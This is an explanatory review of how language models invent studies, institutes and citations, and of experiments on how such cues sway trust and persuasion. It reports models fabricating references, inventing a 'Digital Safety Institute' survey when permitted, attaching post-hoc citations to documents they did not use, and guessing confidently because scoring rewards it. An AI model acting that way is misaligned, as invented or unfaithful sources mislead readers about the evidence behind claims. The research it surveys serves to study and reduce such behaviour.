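# Invented studies, institutions and experts as persuasion in machine-generated text

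## What authority cues are and how a language model comes to invent them

Language models are programs that write by continuing a text, one fragment at a time. Much of what they write contains *authority cues*, which are features of a text that suggest a claim has a credible source, such as a citation, a statistic, the name of an institute or an expert with a title. Some of these sources are not real, and a reader usually cannot tell which from the text alone. Research on invented authority cues draws on the psychology of persuasion, machine learning and library science.

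One sentence can contain several authority cues. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had people debate GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. While preparing its reply in a debate about moderating social media, the model wrote, "A survey conducted by the Digital Safety Institute found that 62%" of users think moderation makes discussion healthier, with engagement 2.3 times higher as a result.

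The word "survey" implies that somebody collected data. "Digital Safety Institute" names an organisation that sounds official and specialised. The figures, 62% and 2.3, are precise enough to suggest a count. A title such as "Professor" would be a further cue, but the line names no person. The researchers had told the model that it could make up statistics where no authentic ones existed, and it gave no reference for the survey. The institute's name appeared only in a private exchange between copies of the model. The reply to the human opponent mentioned only "a study" and the 62%, which left almost nothing to look up.

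### Four faults

A false or misleading source can have any of four things wrong with it:

- The work does not exist. This is a *fabricated reference*. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a paper listed on Google Scholar under the names Williamson and Piattoeva, two researchers who did publish on related topics but never wrote that paper.
- The work exists but its details are wrong: the year, an initial, the journal. Google Scholar itself sometimes shows a wrong year, Tay notes, after merging an early draft with the published version.
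- The work exists but does not support the claim. This is an *unsupported citation*. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, illustrate it with a model that correctly gives an adult dose as 100 mg and then cites a document that puts it at 10 mg.
- The institution or expert behind the claim is fictitious. The Digital Safety Institute belongs here if no such body exists.

A reference that pairs a real author with an invented title could be classed as fabricated or as a real reference with wrong details. A workable test is whether the reference still leads to one particular work. Unsupported citations are harder to catch because a search for the title finds a real work. Dassen and colleagues deliberately included one in their introduction, where they cite Shakespeare's Sonnets as one of two sources for a sentence about how citations raise trust. They disclose this only on the last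 page of the text.

### Why readers lean on sources

Psychologists have long studied the influence of a trusted name under the term source credibility, which a Macmillan textbook defines as being both expert and trustworthy. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students short articles on four current controversies, including whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription and whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. They attributed the same article to different sources for different students. For example, some students read the submarine article as the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others read it as coming from *Pravda*.

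When the article carried a trusted name, a net 23.0% of cases moved towards its position (moves towards it minus moves away), compared with 6.6% when it carried a distrusted name, a gap of 16.4 percentage points. Many later experiments instead report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) follows the usual convention that a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

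The 1951 result is often oversimplified. The main analysis rests on 61 students. On submarines, the trusted source produced a net opinion change of 36% and the distrusted source produced none, but on the future of cinemas the distrusted source did slightly better. Students learned the same facts whichever source was named. After four weeks, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Agreement with them had fallen and agreement with the distrusted sources had risen, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14% respectively. Hovland and Weiss thought people remembered the content but stopped connecting it with its source.

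They also had no condition with a neutral source, as they acknowledged, so they could not tell whether a trusted source adds persuasion or a distrusted one reduces it. This matters a lot for invented authority, because a writer who makes up an institute is choosing between an impressive source and no source, while the study compared Oppenheimer with *Pravda*.

Hovland and Weiss also used invented sources. They describe some of their eight sources as "fictitious (but plausible)" but do not say which. Before reading anything, 94.7% of the students rated the "New England Journal of Biology and Medicine" trustworthy, the highest score of the eight. Its name is very close to that of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so at least some students probably trusted it because of the resemblance.

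Chanthika Pornpitakpan's 2004 review of five decades of experiments on source credibility concluded that credible sources generally persuade more than less credible ones, though the effect depends on many conditions. Two theories from the 1980s explain a good part of the variation. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguished a central route to persuasion, in which readers weigh the argument, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on something easier, such as who is speaking. Shelly Chaiken made a similar distinction between systematic and heuristic processing. Readers who know the subject or already have a settled view of it rely less on the source than someone reading about an unfamiliar drug when tired.

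Relying on the source is reasonable if the cue is hard or risky to fake. Suppose that writers with good evidence give a reference nine times in ten, while writers with none do so one time in ten, because forging a reference is tedious and being caught is embarrassing. A reference then multiplies the odds that the writer has evidence by nine. If forging became so easy and safe that the second group also gave references nine times in ten, the multiplier would drop to one, and a reference would carry no information about whether the writer has evidence.

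Checking was never much of a safeguard against invented references. Tay cites an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003) that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. Invented references were probably uncommon because making them up was laborious and risky, and a language model removes the labour.

### How a model produces a fabricated reference

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. All three titles sound right for Kalai's field, but none is correct, and the dissertation dates from 2001.

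A reference has a surname, a year, a title, an institution or journal, and perhaps a volume and page numbers, nearly always in one of a few orders. This pattern is so common in training text that a model can easily continue it. At each point the model assigns probabilities to possible next fragments, and after a machine-learning researcher's name and the word "dissertation", fragments like "algorithms" and "learning" get high probabilities. The model then generates a plausible university and year in the same way. Unless someone has connected it to a search tool, it does all this without checking a catalogue.

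The form is learnable because it follows rules. The content is not, and Kalai and colleagues turn that difference into a theorem about *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare writing statements with an easier job, sorting finished statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting as well, by accepting whatever it gives a high enough probability. So a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

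error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible but wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from real frequencies. Someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. With both terms small, the bound depends mainly on the sorting error. Models sort spelling well because it has patterns, but birthdays have none and dissertation titles have no useful ones. For arbitrary facts like these, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. According to the paper, large models seldom get Einstein's dissertation title wrong because many texts mention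 it, so the risk is mainly with obscure works.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of false output on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues disagree that invention is therefore inevitable. A program that has a fixed list of questions and answers and replies "I don't know" to everything else never errs. The dispute seems to be mostly about whether declining to answer counts as a failure.

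A model could learn to decline to answer in *post-training*, the later stage in which developers shape its behaviour, but the scoring they use often discourages this. When a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while an honest "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten prominent benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a model trained on their ratings picks up the preference. A complete reference with page numbers looks much more confident than "there is a paper on this, but I can't recall which". Applying the argument to references is still an inference, because the theorem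 concerns facts in general and the dissertation question is only a telling anecdote.

Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, takes the questions a model did not get right and measures the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. In autumn 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The test covers facts, not references, so it does not measure how often any model fabricates references.

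### Citations attached after the answer

Many current systems use *retrieval*, which means they look up documents and give them to the model to answer from and cite. The documents are real, so a citation to one of them cannot be a fabricated reference, but it can still misrepresent where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalization for cases where the model answers from what it learned in training and then cites whichever document seems to match. Asked for the capital of Germany, it might answer "Berlin" and cite a page on Berlin's nightlife. It might also cite a page that does name the capital, in which case the citation is correct even though the model didn't use that page to answer.

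Wallat and colleagues tested for this with Command R+, a model built for retrieval. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, pasted it into a document that did not otherwise support the claim, and ran the question again. The model cited the doctored document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, and in 57% when it was a relevant one that the model had not cited the first time.

Khurana and colleagues credit the 57% figure to Dassen and colleagues and apply it to retrieval systems in general. But the figure comes from one model in one condition, and it measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

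A later replication found much lower rates. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, and compared each result with a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the answer stayed the same but the citation moved to the cartoon. Using previously uncited documents, they got this result for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and for 2.9% on a set based on other web text. Khan and Bhuyan concede that citing a passage after the words are added could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

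They also tested three versions of the same model that other groups had trained with rewards for correct answers. Two cited no more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The experiment could have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points. Still, the result fits the scoring argument, because the rewards didn't depend on whether the citation was correct.

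Dassen and colleagues found that when two small Llama models cited documents correctly, the parts that store learned knowledge were more active, as if memory were confirming what the document contained. They measured the contribution of these parts at the moment of citing separately from that of the parts that carry information over from the documents. The finding complicates the idea that bad citations come from a model relying on memory when it should be reading. The signal is real but weak. Of the citations that their best detector flagged in the larger model, only about one in three was wrong.

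### Three routes to a false source

The invented references discussed so far were unintended errors. The Digital Safety Institute line, however, resulted from instructions. Timm and colleagues told the model to make its statistics look as realistic as possible and to include sources, and they found it easy to get convincing but inaccurate ones. A model that never invented sources by accident could still invent them on request.

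Finally, a model can repeat a fabrication that somebody else made. The nonexistent paper attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva had 43 citations on Google Scholar, some from articles dated 2019 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Tay suspects human carelessness, such as a garbled reference that one author after another copied, though he warns that the citing articles come from such poor outlets that even their dates may be wrong. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it searched the web and answered that the paper was real, pointing to a page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake because it found a social media post exposing it, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

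## Measuring what an invented or irrelevant citation does to a reader's trust

ChatGPT accepted the nonexistent paper by Williamson and Piattoeva because another page cited it. People may do something similar, and experiments can measure to what extent. In the basic design, several groups of readers get the same text, and only the citation differs. One group sees no citation, another sees a relevant one, and a third sees a citation to an unrelated or nonexistent source. All the readers then rate how much they trust the text.

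What the result means depends on which groups the researchers compare:

- Relevant citation against none: this shows what a genuine reference adds. It mixes the impression that a reference makes with whatever readers learn by opening it.
- Unrelated or invented citation against none: this shows what the impression is worth by itself, because nothing in the source supports the text.
- Relevant citation against unrelated or invented: this shows whether readers notice the difference. Readers who never look at the source can't notice, so the result depends heavily on how many of them check.

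Results also depend on whether researchers measure trust or reliance. A trust rating measures how someone feels about an answer, while *reliance* is whether they act on it, for example by submitting it as their own answer to a quiz question. In at least one experiment, ratings went up while reliance went down. Unless some of the texts are false, researchers can't tell whether extra trust is a mistake.

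### A small number after a chatbot's answer

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, with 303 paid participants recruited through Prolific. Each participant typed ten questions of their own into a website, and ChatGPT (GPT-4) answered each in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations depending on the participant's group. The citations appeared only as small numbers after the text, and hovering over a number showed its web address.

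For valid citations, the website searched Google for the finished answer and attached the top results. For random citations, it attached links it had found for earlier participants' questions. The random links therefore led to real pages on other subjects, so they didn't support the answer but weren't fabricated.

Ding and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers without citations averaged 7.73, answers with one citation 8.10 and answers with five 8.17. Trust was significantly higher with one or five citations than with none, but the difference between one and five was not significant. The researchers had expected five citations to increase trust more than one, and they suggest that a single citation may be enough to reassure people.

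The effect, measured as Cohen's d (the difference in ratings divided by their spread), is about 0.16 for one citation and 0.19 for five, both just under the usual threshold for "small". Answers to factual questions scored 0.37 points higher than answers to other questions, so the kind of question mattered about as much as whether the answer had a citation.

It is also less certain than the published significance levels suggest. The analysis treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them. Some people are generous with a ten-point scale and others are stingy, so ten ratings from one person contain less information than ten ratings from ten people. The usual correction multiplies the standard error (the margin of uncertainty around an estimate) by

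√(1 + 9ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from stable differences between people. By this correction, the citation effect would stop being significant at the usual 5% level if ρ were above roughly 0.44. That would be high but not absurd for ratings of this kind.

The design also has a smaller problem. The website needed extra time to search for links, so cited answers arrived after a short delay. Readers might assume from the delay that the system is working harder.

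### Did random citations raise trust?

The abstract reports that citations increased trust and that this "held true even when the citations were random", but the paper never directly tests whether random citations as a whole increased trust.

The paper does report a regression, a calculation that estimates several influences at once. Having a citation added 0.39 points, and having a random one took away 0.27, so random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than no citation. With groups of this size, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.1 points even before correcting for repeated ratings, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

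Even the subtraction is doubtful. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 saw random ones. With that mix, the regression implies that cited answers should average about 0.28 points more than uncited ones, but the gap in the raw averages is 0.41. The regression also adjusts for age, politics and other factors, which could account for some of the mismatch. Alternatively, some people in the no-citation group may have been labeled "random" in the data, in which case the subtraction would not give the right comparison.

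Ding and colleagues made one direct comparison, between uncited answers and answers whose random citations the participant had checked. The averages were 7.73 and 7.55, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). This doesn't establish whether random citations affect trust either, because people who check a citation often already doubt the answer.

The reported 0.27-point penalty for random citations is hard to explain. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and in the rest a random citation looked the same as a valid one. If the penalty came entirely from answers where people saw the address, trust in those answers would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. But checked answers with random citations averaged only about 0.6 points below cited answers in general, and trust did not drop on the questions that followed a check. The penalty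 could well be a chance difference between the two groups of people, or between the questions they asked. The correction for repeated ratings would make it statistically insignificant if ρ were above about 0.16, which is an ordinary value.

Still, the low rate of checking is better evidence that a bare citation raises trust than the random condition is. In nine out of ten cited answers, the participant saw only the citation number, so the higher ratings can't have come from anything in the source. The study doesn't show whether people were wrong to trust the answers, because Ding and colleagues didn't vary or score their accuracy.

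### Links in AI search

Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral (2025) came closer to testing invented references. They ran a preregistered, randomised experiment on AI search with a large sample representative of the US population. On average, participants trusted AI search less than traditional search. Reference links raised their trust in the AI results, even when the links were incorrect or hallucinated.

Li and Aral also tried highlighting parts of an answer to show the system's confidence in them. People then trusted the answer less and were less willing to share it, even when the system's confidence was high. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, found that colour-coded highlighting helped people catch a model's errors and make more accurate decisions. These findings are compatible because one concerns trust and the other concerns accuracy.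 Readers give lower trust ratings whether they become suspicious of everything in an answer or only of its errors, but they make better decisions only in the second case.

Search Arena (2025) is a public platform where people put their own questions to two search-connected models and vote for the answer they prefer. Across about 12,000 votes, users tended to favour answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims attached to them.

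Search Arena did not randomise the number of citations, so answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. Its result also seems to conflict with the finding by Ding and colleagues that five citations did no better than one. This may be because Search Arena's voters saw two answers together and could compare the number of links, while each of Ding's participants always saw the same number of citations. Preferring one answer to another is also weaker than trusting either.

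### When sources made people less likely to accept a wrong answer

The main evidence on the other side comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight factual yes-or-no or either-or questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from "Theta", a fictional AI system, and didn't know that it was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and every participant saw all the combinations.

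The researchers deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. The table gives the main results.

| | Bare answer | Sources only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Rating of a wrong answer's justification (1–7) | 2.81 | 3.90 | 5.51 | 5.44 |
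| Confidence in own final answer when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.43 | 5.47 | 5.61 |

Adding sources to a bare answer reduced agreement by ten percentage points when the answer was wrong and raised it by six when the answer was right, a statistically significant difference. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

The ratings went the other way. When Theta was wrong, people who saw sources rated its justification higher and were more confident in their own final answers. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, they could have reported that sources make wrong answers more convincing. Their ratings agree with the results of Ding and colleagues, who didn't measure reliance.

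The last two columns matter more because chatbots rarely give a bare answer in practice. When an answer already included an explanation, adding sources lowered agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. That is almost the same as the rate for a bare wrong answer, so the sources did little more than undo the increase caused by the explanation.

The experiment favoured the sources in several ways. They were all real and relevant, and most of their information was accurate, so anyone who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when its answer conflicted with the sources. An invented reference gives readers nothing to check an answer against. Theta also made many mistakes that the sources could correct, whereas a system that is usually right would make fewer. Participants saw answers both with and without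 sources, which made a missing source conspicuous. Twenty-nine said that they had rejected some of Theta's answers because sources were missing, and one called the absence of links a "red flag". People who only ever see uncited answers may not react this way.

Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help and could even do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Their results therefore support giving readers good sources, and don't contradict Li and Aral's finding that bad links raise trust.

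### How often readers check

A false citation that nobody opens costs the writer nothing. These are the rates at which people checked:

| Experiment | What counted as a check | Cited answers checked | People who checked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation number | 9.8% | 42% |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Clicking a link | 25.8% | 39% |
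| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud study | Clicking a link | 63.8% | not reported |

Moving the mouse over a citation is a very light check, since it shows the source's address but not the page. It may also be accidental. People with five citations were much more likely to do it at least once than people with one (58% against 25%), perhaps because five numbers are easier to move the mouse over by chance.

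In the think-aloud study, 16 people explained their reasoning to a researcher over video call while using ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues caution that this setting can change how people behave, and participants clicked sources at more than twice the rate seen in the online experiment. People at home with nobody watching probably click at a rate closer to the online figure, or below it if the question doesn't matter much to them. Individuals also varied widely. In the online experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source, while 45 clicked one every time they had the chance.

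When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who were given none. Even with relevant pages open, people usually ended up with the wrong answer. Participants decided for themselves whether to click, so some of the gap may be due to differences between people who click and people who don't.

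The same caution applies to the link that Ding and colleagues found between checking citations and lower trust. They only observed who checked, so the decrease in trust that their abstract reports "when participants checked the citations" may not be an effect of checking. Doubt may have led people to check, what they saw may have led them to doubt, or wary people may doubt and check more. The researchers' own theory favours the explanation that doubt led to checking, because it treats trust as a willingness to stop monitoring someone. Men, liberals and city dwellers also checked more often.

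In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park varied whether the citation matched the answer. When people opened the source, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching citation and 16% of answers whose citation was about something else. They opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others.

This was a pilot with six participants. Its figures imply that when people did not open the source, they accepted nearly all the mismatched answers but only about 62% of the matched ones, which is strange because they had no way to tell the two apart without looking. The study is a reasonable template for a larger experiment, but its percentages are very weak evidence.

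A rough calculation shows how a false citation can raise average trust when few readers check it. Suppose it adds 0.4 points of trust for each reader who doesn't check, about the size of the effect that Ding and colleagues found. If 10% of readers check, their trust would have to fall by an average of 3.6 points to cancel the gain. If 26% check, a fall of about 1.1 points is enough. Participants in the think-aloud study did lose confidence when links failed to open or led to irrelevant pages, but readers who never click won't discover these problems.

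### False stories with scientific references

In the chatbot experiments, the source is a link attached to an answer. A false story can also include the source in its text, for example by naming a university and describing what its scientists discovered. *Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021) tested stories of this kind, written by people, in four preregistered experiments with US adults.

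Two of the experiments concerned the "Valza Virus", which the researchers had made up. In one version of the story, scientists at prominent universities said their laboratory studies proved that the government had created the virus. In the other, activists made the accusation. The other two experiments used the claim that genetically modified food causes tumours, and the scientific version cited a real study that a journal had published and later retracted. Only the virus experiments, then, tested the effect of invented science.

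Participants rated the story on a five-point scale for qualities such as being credible and probably true. The scientific version of the virus story scored 3.79 against 3.38 for the activist version in the first experiment, and 3.52 against 3.08 in the second. Across all four experiments the effect was 0.43 on Hedges' g, which is interpreted much like Cohen's d. That is over twice the effect in Ding and colleagues' experiment, but the comparison is loose because the authority here was part of the story and the alternative was an activist rather than no source. Some of the gap may come from distrust of the activists, as it may have come from distrust of *Pravda* when Hovland and Weiss compared it with Oppenheimer.

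O'Brien and colleagues were mainly interested in who is vulnerable. Among people with high trust in science, the scientific version raised belief by 0.50 on the same measure. Among people with low trust, the effect was 0.06, which was not significant. The obvious summary is that trust in science makes people gullible, but the averages from the first experiment point to something more specific:

| Belief in the virus story (1–5) | Activist version | Scientific version |
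|---|---|---|
| High trust in science | 2.90 | 3.77 |
| Low trust in science | 3.90 | 3.82 |

People with low trust in science believed the conspiracy story whether it came from activists or scientists. People with high trust were sceptical when it came from activists, but believed it about as much as the low-trust group when it came from scientists.

The same pattern appeared when participants voted on whether to send the article to students in a class on current events. Among those with high trust in science, the estimated chance of voting to share it rose from 59% to 76% with the scientific version. Among those with low trust, it was around 90% for either version. In the second experiment, which used a sample designed to match the US population, the corresponding difference in sharing was not significant.

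Careless answering might explain part of the result. The trust scale has eight statements, and agreeing with five of them counts as distrust. Someone who ticked "strongly agree" for every statement would score 2.5, almost exactly what the researchers use as the low-trust point in the first experiment, and would also give every version of the story the highest belief rating. Such respondents could make the low-trust group look both credulous and indifferent to sources. The researchers removed people who failed a simple attention check in the first two experiments, but a survey error made the check unusable in the third.

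People who did better on a short test of scientific method believed the false stories less overall. In the third experiment, however, the scientific version also swayed these people most, though only with the set of articles that described the retracted study in detail. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that training in methods teaches people to look for details such as peer review and experimental data, and readers could not tell from the article that the study had been retracted. A model can easily supply such details for a study that never took place.

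Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) showed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries computer-generated, profound-sounding nonsense credited to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In every country, people judged the scientist's nonsense more credible. Religious people showed the same preference, but more weakly. A simple program generated the text by stringing together New Age vocabulary, so the result doesn't depend on the fluency of modern models. Like the Yale experiment, the study had no condition without a source.

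### When the name of the source changes little

Nicholas Dias, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) found a much smaller effect. In survey experiments with nearly 7,000 Americans, they made the publishers of news headlines more visible, as a social media platform might do to fight misinformation. This did little to change how well people told true headlines from false ones.

The researchers' explanation is that a publisher's name usually adds little to what people can already guess from the headline. Headlines from outlets people trust mostly sound plausible, while those from outlets they distrust often sound far-fetched. The name can change a judgement only when it conflicts with the impression the headline gives, for instance when a respected newspaper runs an unlikely story.

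Readers had much less knowledge with which to judge claims about the Valza Virus, since nobody could have heard of it before. Kim and colleagues' participants were also mostly unable to judge Theta's answers from what they knew. If that is the reason for the different results, invented authority should have the most effect on unfamiliar and technical claims. Those are also the claims for which a language model is most likely to make up a reference.

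## Measuring how much invented evidence adds to persuasion

To find out how far an invented study shifts people's beliefs, researchers have to measure belief separately from trust. When Theta's wrong answers came with sources, trust ratings and agreement moved in opposite directions.

### The before-and-after design

The usual method has three steps. People rate how much they agree with a statement, then read a message or talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rate their agreement again. Ratings can also drift for reasons that have nothing to do with the message. Some people answer carelessly or try to please the researcher, and people who start with an unusually extreme rating tend to give a more ordinary one the second time (regression to the mean). A control group measures this drift:

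effect of a message = average change among people who got it − average change among people who didn't

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories that people believed in. Belief fell by 14.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

Finding out what invented evidence adds takes a second subtraction:

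effect of invention = effect of the message with invented evidence − effect of the same message without it

It is difficult to keep the message the same with and without invented evidence, because taking an invented survey out of a paragraph usually removes a number and a step in the argument as well. A difference in belief could come from the authority cue, the quantity of fact-like claims, or the argument those claims support, and most experiments change at least two of these together.

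### Giving a model permission to invent

The idea that inventing evidence makes text more persuasive comes in large part from an early test by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. They had several Claude models write arguments of about 250 words on little-debated topics, such as whether to regulate emotional AI companions. They used four prompts. One asked for a case that would win over a sceptic, one for the rhetoric of an expert persuader, and one for logical reasoning. The fourth allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument, and arguments written from the fourth prompt shifted their ratings most overall.

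That prompt allowed three kinds of invention at once, so the result can't be attributed to the invented sources specifically. The control condition was also rather easy to pass. Readers saw arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their ratings. People who hold firm on such facts can still be swayed on a question they have never considered.

Timm and colleagues built on this result in the debates that produced the Digital Safety Institute. Each of their 33 participants completed six rounds in random order, for 198 trials in total. Participants debated GPT-4o-mini in four rounds and only read an argument in the other two. The table shows how often they moved towards the side being argued to them.

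| Condition | Moved towards the argument | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, personalised and with statistics | 51.0% | 34–68% |
| Argument written by the model | 45.9% | 29–63% |
| Debate with statistics, invented if necessary | 43.5% | 27–60% |
| Debate without special instructions | 42.7% | 26–60% |
| Debate, personalised | 34.0% | 17–51% |
| Argument written by a person | 32.1% | 16–48% |

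The highest-scoring condition reached 51%, against 32% for the human-written arguments, but it combined invented statistics with a live debate, personal details about the opponent and a private planning discussion between three copies of the model. The debate that added only invented statistics is a better test of their effect, and it beat the plain debate by less than one percentage point.

With 33 people per condition, this result doesn't show that invented statistics are useless. If the conditions are treated as independent, the confidence interval for the difference is about −23 to +25 points. Even the 19-point gap between the top and bottom rows has an interval of about −5 to +42. Reliably detecting a rise from 43% to 53% would take nearly 400 people in each of two separate groups.

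The model may also have chosen its statistics badly. In one debate about making companies disclose their climate impact, it tried to persuade a supporter of regulation with figures on what reporting would cost the companies.

### The number of claims

A far larger experiment suggests that the quantity of evidence matters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues with adults in the UK. They randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. The prompt to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a basic prompt that just said to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on moral reframing and on deep canvassing, a sympathetic interviewing technique used in political campaigns, did worse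 than the basic prompt.

The abstract and an earlier preprint both give the sample as 76,977 participants. The researchers analysed more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, and some people had two. The participant figure is the sum of three separate samples (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), so anyone who joined two of the studies would count twice, and the number of different people could be lower.

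Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, its interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

Accuracy, however, fell from 78% of claims under other prompts to 62% when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the facts-and-evidence prompt. This doesn't show that the false claims did the persuading, because the model also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. People therefore heard about twice as many accurate claims as well, over 15 compared with fewer than 8.

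Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether invented evidence adds to persuasion by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It persuaded people 0.7 points less than the same model with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.157). This is limited evidence that invention doesn't help, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so both groups saw nearly the same mix of true and false claims. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims showed no extra persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

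In *How do AI models persuade?* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the study with four universities, cautions that the findings do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. It suggests that the falsehoods arise because a model under pressure to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

A later experiment directly limited how much the AI could write. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI systems against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI replied almost instantly, wrote 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54, and moved opinion by 4.6 points more. The researchers then coached the debaters and made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. Its advantage disappeared (0.0 points,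 interval −1.7 to +1.6). A 50-word message has less room for both arguments and facts, so the result shows that output matters but doesn't identify which part of it.

### Evidence, argument or source

*Just the Facts* changed one feature of the conversation at a time. In its first study, the ordinary chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points. When the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the reduction was only 3.8 points. They detected no difference from the other changes, which were announcing the chatbot's intention to persuade, presenting the exchange as a debate, and telling the chatbot to inform instead of persuade.

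One of those changes produced a result that doesn't fit the theory that quantity drives persuasion. Telling the chatbot to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut the number of claims from 26 to 18 per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, belief should have fallen by about 2.6 points less than before. Instead, it fell by an estimated 2.7 points more, with an interval from 1.5 less to 6.9 more. The 0.3 rate comes from British political opinions and might not apply to conspiracy theories. A chatbot asked to be brief might also drop its weakest claims first.

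Costello, Pennycook and Rand think their results favor a content-based account, in which people respond to relevant counterevidence, over a source-based one, in which they defer to an AI that seems neutral and expert. Each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI added about 2 points to the effect, but even people with fairly low trust moved by nearly 11 points.

This is good evidence that deference to the chatbot is not the main cause. It is much weaker evidence about the influence of the institutes and experts that a chatbot names, because someone who distrusts ChatGPT may still trust a university it mentions. The version without evidence also did not separate the effect of facts from that of sources, because its messages contained much less factual rebuttal and fewer mentions of sources and experts than the ordinary ones, according to an AI model's ratings.

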